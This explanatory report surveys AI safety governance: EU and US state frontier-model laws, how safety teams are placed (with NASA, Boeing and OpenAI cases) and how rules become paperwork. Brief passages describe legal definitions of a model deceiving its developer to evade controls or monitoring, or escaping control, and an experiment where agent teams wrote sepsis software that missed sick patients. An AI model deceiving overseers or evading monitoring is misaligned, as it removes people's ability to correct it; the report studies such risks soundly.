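The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies. Each was titled "Simple request for information". The European Union's new rules on AI systems, as opposed to models, use similar words for a request that a company may decline to answer, though any answer it gives must be accurate. Mätzler warns that the August requests were less simple than the title implies.

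*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No fine under the rules for general-purpose models appears to have followed by early December. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises complaints that the Commission enforces the Act too slowly and has too few resources. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on annual EU budget negotiations.

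### Three states make the framework compulsory

California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois copied this wording, the thresholds and most of the other provisions.

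A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
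|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
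| Protection for whistleblowers in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Earlier versions of New York's act looked stricter, with outside audits, whistleblower protection and higher fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final act creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write detailed rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows this office to add reporting and publication requirements, but doesn't mention a power to set safety thresholds.

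Under the New York act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a large AI developer. Illinois has a similar rule from January 2027.

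### Following a text that the company wrote

All three acts require a developer to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This is the biggest change from voluntary policies. Anthropic's late evaluations led only to an entry in its log, but under SB 53 a developer could be penalized for missing a date set in its framework.

The acts list ten topics that a framework must cover, but set almost no minimum for what it says about them. The topics include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights, and risks from models that only the company's staff use. A developer has to describe its thresholds, but AGORA's text has no rule on how low they must be. A framework that promised outside assessment "where appropriate" would arguably cover that topic. New York's attorney general has a better argument against a vague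 framework because the state's act says "in detail", but nobody can test that argument in court before 2027.

Together, these two features put the developer that promises the most at the greatest legal risk, so they reward cautious wording more than cautious engineering. A court could find that xAI had broken its numerical limit on answers to restricted questions, but it would be very hard to prove that NVIDIA had broken its vague promise about pausing development. Anthropic's clause on reporting deviations from its safeguards would also give a prosecutor little basis for a case.

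Companies do face some pressure to write strong frameworks and follow them. The frameworks are public, so journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them. The acts also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, so a company can't publish an impressive framework and ignore it. But a company can weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore drop a promise to stop, as Anthropic did.

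The acts also cover internal use, which many company policies barely address. A large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that its own staff use, normally every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it. A "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report such deception even if nobody was hurt.

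California relies heavily on employees to reveal a breach, but its act protects those who report one only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a skipped evaluation would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the annual audit as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Auditors need access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and to the unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

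Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviation. Because the developer must comply with its own framework, the auditor has to examine whether staff followed it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit requirement goes further than the yearly outside check in Anthropic's policy because Anthropic can't drop it by revising the policy.

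The audit checks whether a developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. The law firm Akerman compares the act to securities law, under which a company has to disclose its risks and investors judge them. If a framework allows the release of a model with a one in ten chance of giving useful help with a weapon, and the developer's records show that the model met that limit, the auditor would report compliance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation, although a yearly audit makes a missed target much easier to find.

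Illinois delayed both the framework duty and the audit until January 2028, so the first reports may not appear until late that year. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then. They also note that Illinois passed the act even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. By its own terms, California's act gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so Congress could still replace parts of this system.

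### Penalties and thresholds

The state penalties are tiny next to the EU's. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum is

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of the same revenue. Even the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is 0.015 percent. Penalties could add up if a court counted each missed test separately, but none of the acts defines what counts as one violation. A public lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the penalties, particularly if it showed that the company had misled customers about safety.

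The main penalties also apply only to large developers. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it doesn't face these penalties if it fails to do so. A large company could also fall outside the acts by building a dangerous model with less computing than the threshold. The threshold counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, but it measures computing, not ability, and better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

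### The wrong dose under both sets of laws

In the EU, the rules for the medicine app depend mainly on what its maker says it is for. If the firm offers it as a tool for working out a child's dose, the app is probably a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would also make it a high-risk AI system. If the firm offers it as a source of general information about medicines, it may be neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. The AI Act would then require little more than telling parents that they are dealing with AI and supporting staff training on AI. This gives the firm a reason to describe the app as general information, though a regulator could disagree with that description.

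If the app is high-risk and goes on sale after August 2, 2028, the firm must consider the effect on children and foreseeable misuse, such as parents entering pounds as kilograms. It must try a design solution, such as a fixed dose limit, before it relies on a warning. It must also set the tolerable rate of dangerous answers before testing, and an outside assessor reviews the evidence. These duties address most of the ways the app could give a wrong dose, provided the assessor knows enough about medicines to question the firm's threshold.

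The data duty is poorly suited to the app. The firm didn't choose the web pages used to train the model and can't inspect them, so it can hardly show that they were as free of errors as possible. It depends on the model's developer for whatever evidence exists.

The European Union strengthened the developer's duties in this relationship in the Omnibus. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For general-purpose models, this applies even if the model is open source. If a firm instead turns a complete AI system, such as a ready-made chat assistant, into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the firm about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. Regulators will be able to fine companies that break either rule.

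The second duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could avoid this duty to the app firm by saying so in its terms of use. The exemption doesn't extend to the written agreement for supplying a model, so a firm that builds its own app on the model is better protected than one that adapts a finished assistant.

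Since August 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to give firms that build on it documentation of what the model can and can't do. This duty doesn't require the developer to test the model on medicine doses. A wrong dose probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk under Article 55 either, even if many apps use the same model, because such a risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models also get doses wrong.

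The three state acts hardly apply to the example. The app firm has no duties under them because it didn't train the model. The developer does, but a wrong dose doesn't involve a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. Even if the same error injured 1,000 children in separate homes, it would not fit the definition of a catastrophic risk. The developer must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions and a way for people to contact it, so the firm could learn that the developer advises against medical use, and the parent could report the answer. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and faulty products, which the acts leave in place, would have to cover the rest.

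## Who can stop the work

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will be able to report that a developer broke its own safety framework, but the model will probably be on sale by the time the report comes out. Delaying a release usually requires someone inside the company. Whether that person succeeds depends on what they know, when they learn it, who pays them and whether anyone has to follow their decisions.

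### Three places to put a pharmacist

Suppose the firm behind the medicine app hires a pharmacist to catch dangerous doses. It could put the pharmacist in a separate safety team with its own head and budget. The team would have no stake in the launch date, but it would rely on the developers for information and might first see the app a week before launch.

The firm could instead put the pharmacist on the product team. The pharmacist could then object when somebody first suggests letting the model write doses as ordinary text, before anyone has built it. But the product manager, who is responsible for the launch date, would decide the pharmacist's pay.

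The pharmacist could instead work with the product team every day and report to a head of safety outside it. The pharmacist would then get information early and keep some independence, but may come to side with the team.

| | Separate safety team | Safety staff inside product and research teams | Embedded staff who report to an independent head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Whatever the developers hand over | Direct, from daily work | Direct, from daily work |
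| Timing | Often late, close to release | From the first design | From the first design |
| Budget | Its own, though senior managers can cut it | Part of the product's budget | From the independent head |
| Power to block a release | Strong if its head has a veto, otherwise advice only | Weak, since the product manager can overrule them | Through the head, if the head has a veto |

An organisation chart can be misleading about which of these a company has. NASA and Boeing both had safety staff who looked independent on paper, but investigators found that the programme under scrutiny controlled them.

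### NASA's safety staff and the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's space centres, so the people who checked the programme depended on it for their jobs. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at once. Before a launch, this manager had to give an independent assessment of work that was partly their own.

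During the flight, the engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle. Programme managers refused, and the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought this was backwards, because managers of a high-risk operation should have to prove that it is safe. The engineers also relied on a computer model to assess a piece of debris 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Safety staff added no check of their own and were "largely silent" in the main meetings.

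NASA had been warned for 17 years. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give its head that authority, and the programmes still funded the safety staff. Congress's auditors objected to this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA didn't change it.

The board wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, but it also found that system safety engineering was too far from mainstream engineering to influence the shuttle's design. Its main recommendation was an independent technical authority that would control the engineering requirements, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no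 responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in a report for FlightGlobal.

Waivers mattered because the programme used so many. Its hazard list included 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

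The board's models included the US Navy's submarine safety programme, where managers can't relax a requirement without approval from the organisation that owns it. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force launches from the design stage onwards. The board cites a failure rate of 2.9 percent with these checks, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The checks may not explain the whole difference, because the Air Force may also have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

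### Boeing engineers who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

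The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. About 1,500 Boeing employees were "authorized representatives", who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

Boeing appointed, paid and managed these embedded representatives, although on paper they answered to an independent authority. Under an older system, such engineers had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but by the time of the MAX, Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem.

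The representatives had the early, detailed information that a separate team often lacks. Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay that the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Those representatives didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required it. In 2016 another representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments, decided that there was "no real requirement violation", and never passed the concern on. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the first flight that crashed and four times on the second.

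The committee called for the representatives to have better training, closer oversight and a direct way to raise concerns with the FAA. Because the FAA very rarely removed representatives, the committee also wanted it to act quickly against those who served the company's interests. The committee wrote that the pilot's test result was a strong reason to impose a duty to disclose such information.

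A direct reporting line to the FAA would not have been enough, because FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on another aircraft. The head of an independent reporting line can also give in to pressure.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its suggestion that better communication might have prevented the crashes was made in hindsight. The main figures are harder to dispute because the count of delegated tasks comes from the Transportation Department's inspector general and the survey was Boeing's own.

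### What carries over to AI

AI companies face the same pressures over launch dates, and most of the people who understand a new model work for its developer. The Boeing findings are most relevant to the embedded evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have started to let in. Unlike Boeing's representatives, these evaluators work for outside groups, but this advantage will help little if they need the company's permission to share their findings with anyone else.

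Some of the lessons apply less well to AI. A shuttle launch is a single event, whereas an AI company may use a model internally for months before releasing it and update it many times afterwards. A veto that applies only to the public launch would not cover the internal use or the updates. The FAA also had a legal duty to certify the 737 MAX, while no US law requires a regulator to certify a chat model. The last check on a model is often a company executive, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

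NASA's proposed technical authority would also have had thousands of written requirements to enforce. Someone with a veto at an AI company has far fewer, and for many hazards has no pass mark. The decision then depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Uncertainty delays release if the product head has to show that a model is safe, but favours release if the safety head has to show that it is dangerous. Uncertainty worked against NASA's engineers in the same way when they couldn't get their pictures.

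### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. It aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

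*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation based on six anonymous sources, reports that the team's share in the quarterly budget was always far below 20% and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. Even a literal reading gave less than it seemed to, because the 20 percent applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Spread evenly, that is 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year. If the company's capacity doubled every year, the team's share in the fourth year would be

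5% / (2 × 2 × 2) ≈ 0.6%

of what OpenAI then had.

In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting computing power grew worse after this, while another said it had been there from the start. Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI closed the team, moving its remaining 25 or so members to other groups.

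Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. There is a good case for this, since researchers who work alongside developers see new models earlier, and even in the original announcement OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the computing power while the team still existed.

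The Superalignment team had a clear goal, well-known leaders and a publicly announced budget, which is much of what supporters of separate safety teams ask for. But it didn't control the budget, so it depended on managers who had other uses for the same chips, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme. Its closure is weaker evidence about who can stop a release, because it was a research team and the announcement gave it no part in approving products.

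### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

The July 2026 merger of safety and research under one executive affected people closer to those decisions. Chen (2026) also reports the merger in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Stan describes the head of safety's departure as the latest in a long line of safety exits and closed teams. In *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, Dent (2026) links the disputed closure of the Preparedness team to a restructuring.

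An executive who heads both research and safety can give safety staff early access to new models and quickly settle disputes over computing power. But the same executive has to weigh safety concerns against the progress of their own research. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected to a similar arrangement, in which the shuttle programme controlled schedule and cost as well as safety and waivers.

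Later events don't fully support either side. OpenAI accepted expensive monitoring for Astra, which would be unlikely if it had stopped taking safety seriously, but earlier in the year it had left its reinforcement learning runs unmonitored. The reorganisation may not have changed who can stop a release, since the chief executive or a delegate has the final say under the Preparedness Framework.

As Holden Karnofsky describes it, Anthropic's work on safeguards against weapons misuse was closer to the third arrangement, because staff in many departments did the work while the Responsible Scaling Officer tracked it from outside.

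### When everyone is responsible

Critics of making safety a requirement at every stage often say that when everyone shares a duty, no one takes responsibility for it. NASA officials, for example, told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But during Columbia's flight, worried engineers emailed one another, and their messages never reached the managers in charge of the mission. People in the managers' meetings felt pressure to stay quiet about subjects outside their own speciality.

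The Navy programmes that the board admired insist on the total responsibility of individuals, and they also have a technical authority that owns the requirements, so a sailor or engineer who finds a fault knows who has to deal with it. A shared duty seems to fail mainly when nobody is assigned to deal with the faults that people find.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested the idea in an experiment with AI agents, not people. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least

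(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. On average across five of Anthropic's Claude models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. The gap was 59 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

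Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients, or try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, although agents that test more may also be more careful in other ways.

The team then tried several remedies. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap, nor did telling programmers to report concerns to the project manager. Safety reviews by other agents didn't reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and worked more consistently across models.

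The evidence was weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. Combining a lead with a specification was again the most reliable remedy, but a lead alone helped only some models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a company can't assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another.

All the models were Claude models, two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and another AI model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. The larger problem is that the results may not apply to people. An agent has no salary or career to protect, and it will probably take charge more readily than a junior engineer who has to contradict a vice-president. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the pressure that Boeing's representatives felt. But it does suggest that even where nobody is afraid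 to speak up, responsibility can lapse because each worker keeps to an assigned task, much as happened on the Atlas missile.

The findings apply most directly to companies that have teams of agents write their software. If the company that makes the medicine app does this, it should make one agent responsible for checking every step from the weight a parent enters to the dose on the screen, and let that agent change any of those steps.

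## How safety requirements turn into paperwork

A company can put one person in charge of safety and still produce little except documents. Paper compliance means meeting the wording of a rule without changing how anyone builds, tests or uses the system. It rarely requires fraud, because the rule usually has gaps that allow it. An organisation may be allowed to decide that the rule doesn't apply to it, choose an easy pass mark, measure something simpler than the hazard, or rewrite the rule. The check may also come too late to affect the design, and failing it may have no consequences.

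Much of the best evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software, because two groups of researchers and the state's auditors have examined how it works.

### Deciding whether the rule applies

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to score or screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

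The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives equal weight to the score and the interview therefore doesn't need an audit, even if another employer using identical software does because it treats the score as the main factor.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students searched as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Emails to the employers turned up two audits that the students had missed.

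This doesn't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, so the researchers could count employers that complied but not employers that didn't. They call this result "null compliance". The sample was also mainly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

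At least one employer did change its hiring practices. It uses automated tools elsewhere but told the researchers that it had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

Cross-cutting rules are generally more prone to this problem because they cover many kinds of product and often have to define their scope by how people use a system. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the medicine app's maker may avoid most duties by presenting the app as general information. The state laws on frontier models leave less room for dispute because their scope depends on computing operations and revenue. But separate rules can also have vague triggers. Local Law 144 requires a single yearly check, and filing in China depends on whether a service can shape public opinion.

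### Choosing the pass mark

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might face a claim under other laws.

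AI companies set their own risk thresholds in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of these frameworks. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them.

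Separate and cross-cutting structures both allow this, but it is easier to spot in a separate public document. Outsiders could compare the twelve frameworks because the companies had published them. A firm that follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 can keep its risk tolerance in an internal file that only its staff and perhaps an auditor will see. IEC 61508 is stricter because, once someone has chosen a tolerable accident rate, the engineers have to derive the pass mark from it.

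### Measuring something easier than the hazard

Even an exact figure can measure the wrong thing. If a hiring tool gives applicants scores, a New York auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer may interview far fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which looks perfectly fair. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of those are men, the ratio for women among the people interviewed is

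0.01 / 0.09 ≈ 0.11

The published audit wouldn't show this.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16 percent used test data, some of which could not show job seekers how a tool treats real people. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

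The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even if it uses the tool differently from the others.

Missing data cause further trouble. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose that another 50 people applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be

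40 / (100 + 50) ≈ 0.27

and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, since it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

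Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish results that could embarrass them. But an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio doesn't show that the tool is generally biased.

A separate safety check that ends in one number is the most likely to turn into paperwork, because the whole result depends on that number. China's 90 percent mark for model output has this weakness, since a model can reach it while failing completely on several risks. Rules that apply at every stage require more measurements, so one bad measure does less damage. But an inspector with eight stages to cover may check only that each has a document, which is also only a proxy for safety.

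### Grading the documents

Independent ratings of AI companies depend heavily on what the companies publish, which is a similar stand-in. The latest broad rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence up to June 3, though not every expert graded every area. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

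Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the frameworks. Their 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety framework | Stelling and colleagues, framework text |
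|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Not rated |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not rated |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not rated |

Among the other companies that Stelling and colleagues rated, G42 of the United Arab Emirates scored highest, at 24 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median for all twelve was 18 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51 percent, so a company could write a much better document without any new ideas.

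Both ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks. The two ratings also cover different versions of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, which included the promise to stop, while the institute's reviewers had version 3. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening the promise but still gave its framework the highest grade.

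Neither rating can show whether a company does what its documents describe. Stelling and colleagues write that they may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They also checked only whether a commitment exists, so a company could get credit for a threshold set so high that nothing would reach it. The Future of Life Institute uses safety benchmark results for four of its indicators and real incidents for another. For much of the rest, it relies on what companies disclose and has to assume that their official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies returned its survey.

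xAI's Grok 4 shows how far text and conduct can differ. The company had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues, but it released the model in 2025 without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish them. That didn't lower xAI's score, because the study graded only the framework. xAI then failed to return the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, where it could have explained its practices.

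Another approach is to test the models directly. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks for getting around refusals. A company can't raise its score by rewriting a policy. But a good refusal rate doesn't show whether the company completed its promised evaluations or protected the model's weights, so the index complements the document ratings.

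### A safety case written thirty years late

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, explained in his speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

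The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise and missed the most important dangers. An outside adviser didn't prevent this, much as Boeing's representatives on the 737 MAX didn't guarantee an independent check.

According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the accident depended on design mistakes made in 1969, 1979 and 1989, long before the document was written, and earlier incidents should have been a warning. By 2001 the fleet had been flying for decades, and any serious finding would have meant altering or grounding aircraft in service. A team in that position has a strong reason to look for evidence that the existing design is acceptable.

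But it wasn't too late to prevent the accident. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He was judging in hindsight, but his conclusion is plausible because the danger was a hot pipe near fuel, which an inspector could have seen. The late start made the work harder, but the assumption that the aircraft was safe did more harm. Karnofsky describes a milder form of this problem at Anthropic, where people who thought a safeguard was unreasonable tended to follow its wording and forget its purpose.

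Frameworks that put safety in a separate section are more likely to leave checks until late. A separate team can write a whole safety document without affecting the design, and a check just before release comes when changes are most expensive. Rules that apply at every stage require someone to look for hazards earlier, although a company can still fill in the early forms afterwards if nobody inspects them at the time.

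A safety check before an AI model's public release may come too late for the company's own staff, who may already be using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. The institute recommends evaluating the risks of internal use before it begins. OpenAI was the only company to disclose whether outside testing came before or after internal use, so the others may be no better.

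### When failure costs nothing

New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation of Local Law 144. For one violation that lasts a year, the maximum is

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500

which would matter to most employers if they expected to pay it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law during its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

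The department relied mainly on complaints. When the auditors called the city's public hotline to make test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

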